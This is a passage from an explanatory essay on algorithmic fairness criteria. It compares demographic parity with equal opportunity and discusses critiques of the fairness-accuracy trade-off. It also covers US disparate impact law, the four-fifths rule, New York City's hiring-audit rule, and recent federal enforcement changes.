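The other main objection is that parity requires errors when base rates truly differ, because a perfect predictor would then violate it. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so an accurate test would not give both sexes the same share of positive results. Criteria that use the true outcome have an advantage here, which *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes as not penalizing a classifier for "legitimate correlation" between group and outcome.

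Much of the disagreement is about when such a correlation is legitimate. One argument for parity is that the groups are equal in the quality that matters and the records are wrong. Rateike and colleagues assume this about university admissions. They take it as self-evident that social groups have the same distribution of potential, even though discrimination can give students with equal potential different grades. A university that admitted students purely on potential would then admit the same share of each group, so requiring parity can help it find the most accurate policy. Random admissions would also achieve parity, so the university still needs features that help predict potential. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption won't hold for every outcome.

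Supporters of parity can also argue that the records are accurate but the difference they show is unjust. A group may default more often because past discrimination left its members with less money for emergencies. In that case parity does lower accuracy, and its supporters have to argue that wider access to loans is worth the additional errors. Equal opportunity doesn't address this injustice, because it requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay their loans despite it.

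The strength of this second argument depends on what happens to people who are wrongly approved. A training course may help someone less prepared for it, while a loan may leave a borrower who can't repay it worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a series of decisions can each meet a fairness criterion without producing fairness in the long run. A decision maker that aims to repair a past injustice should therefore also track what happens to the people it approves.

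Parity is the more useful criterion when there is good reason to think the groups are equally qualified, the records are known to be unreliable, and a wrong approval does little harm. Equal opportunity is more useful when someone has checked the outcomes and the groups may truly differ. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks use parity because it doesn't need reliable outcomes. They sensibly advise comparing base rates before relying on parity, but those rates usually come from the same unreliable records.

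Recording a better measure of the outcome may avoid the dilemma. In the health-care example from the first section, a hospital could measure patients' health directly instead of the cost of their care. Equal opportunity would then compare patients who were equally sick, rather than patients whose care cost the same.

### Is "trade-off" the right description?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that this whole line of research rests on assumptions that researchers rarely state:

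- Accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.
- Strict mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.
- Researchers can measure accuracy and fairness without considering history.
- Collecting more data about marginalized people is a reasonable way to reduce the conflict.

Their main example is redlining, in which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants. They describe lenders recording these applicants as likely defaulters. A model that reproduces those records is "accurate" only in that it agrees with them. Equal opportunity doesn't solve the problem, because it uses the same records to decide who was qualified.

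Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness". The same curve shows how much fairness a decision maker gives up for accuracy, so one could equally call it the cost of accuracy. In their view, the usual wording means that only fairness has to be justified.

A falling curve isn't evidence of a conflict between fairness and true accuracy, because no curve drawn from a fixed set of records can rise as the fairness limit gets stricter. The conflict is real, however, when the records are right and base rates differ, because parity then requires real errors. Wick and colleagues' experiments show that researchers using the same mathematics can find that fairness and accuracy agree when they have better outcomes to measure against.

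Their criticism of data collection is harder to apply when records are bad or missing. A bank that has never lent to a group can learn how people in that group would repay only by lending to some of them.

### What legal tests measure

US employment law combines a test that ignores outcomes with one that often relies on them. In a disparate impact case, workers challenge a practice that disproportionately harms one group, whether or not the employer intended it. They usually start by comparing selection rates. If the disparity is large enough, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, for example with evidence that a hiring test predicts performance. The workers can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

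The four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, belongs to the first step. Researchers often apply it to data unrelated to hiring, the kind of use Fairlearn warns against.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for instance, reports "severe real disparate impact" on the Adult data because a classifier's ratio of selection rates for women and men was 0.078, far below the 0.80 threshold. But these data record people's incomes, not whether anyone hired them. Even a perfect predictor of income would fail the test, with a ratio of about 0.36 in Zhao and Gordon's copy of the data. The classifier's much lower ratio suggests that it made the existing difference worse, but the 0.80 threshold can't distinguish a classifier that does this from one that only reproduces the difference.

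The ratio also depends on whether one counts hires or rejections. If an employer hires 90% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.89 and the employer passes. The rejection rates are 10% and 20%, so their ratio is 0.50.

New York City's audit rule for automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also compares selection rates. An independent auditor has to examine a tool within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer has to publish a summary of the results. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The rule sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool selects people who do the job well.

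For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can understate the disparity in actual hiring. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, 62.5% of the first group and 37.5% of the second score above the median of 0.5, so the ratio is 0.60. If the employer hires only people who score above 0.7, it hires 37.5% and 12.5% of the two groups, a ratio of 0.33. If it hires only those above 0.8, it hires nobody from the second group.

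Federal enforcement has weakened considerably since 2025. In April of that year, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact regulations and asked agencies not to enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. Several agencies have since changed their policies:

- In July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
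- The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August, according to Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.
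- The EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, which had relied partly on disparate impact.

However, an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue employers on their own. The order doesn't repeal state or city laws either. Its main effect is to reduce the help workers can expect from federal agencies.

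Trade-off curves are most relevant to the law in the search for less discriminatory alternatives, because the best attainable curve shows whether an employer could reduce a disparity without losing much accuracy. In the example with evenly spread scores, the first 5-point reduction in the parity gap lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. But that reduction used a different threshold for each group, and US law forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex. A lawful alternative would usually have to come from different features, a different training method or a better measure of performance.

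The search can also miss the best alternative if the records are wrong. In this section's first example, the predictor that copied the records had an overall recorded accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 90%. The predictor that also found the missed people had a recorded accuracy of 90% and a true accuracy of 100%. An employer that considered only alternatives with nearly the same recorded accuracy as the first predictor would reject the better one. To avoid this, it could first have new assessors re-examine a sample of the second group's applicants without seeing the old ratings.
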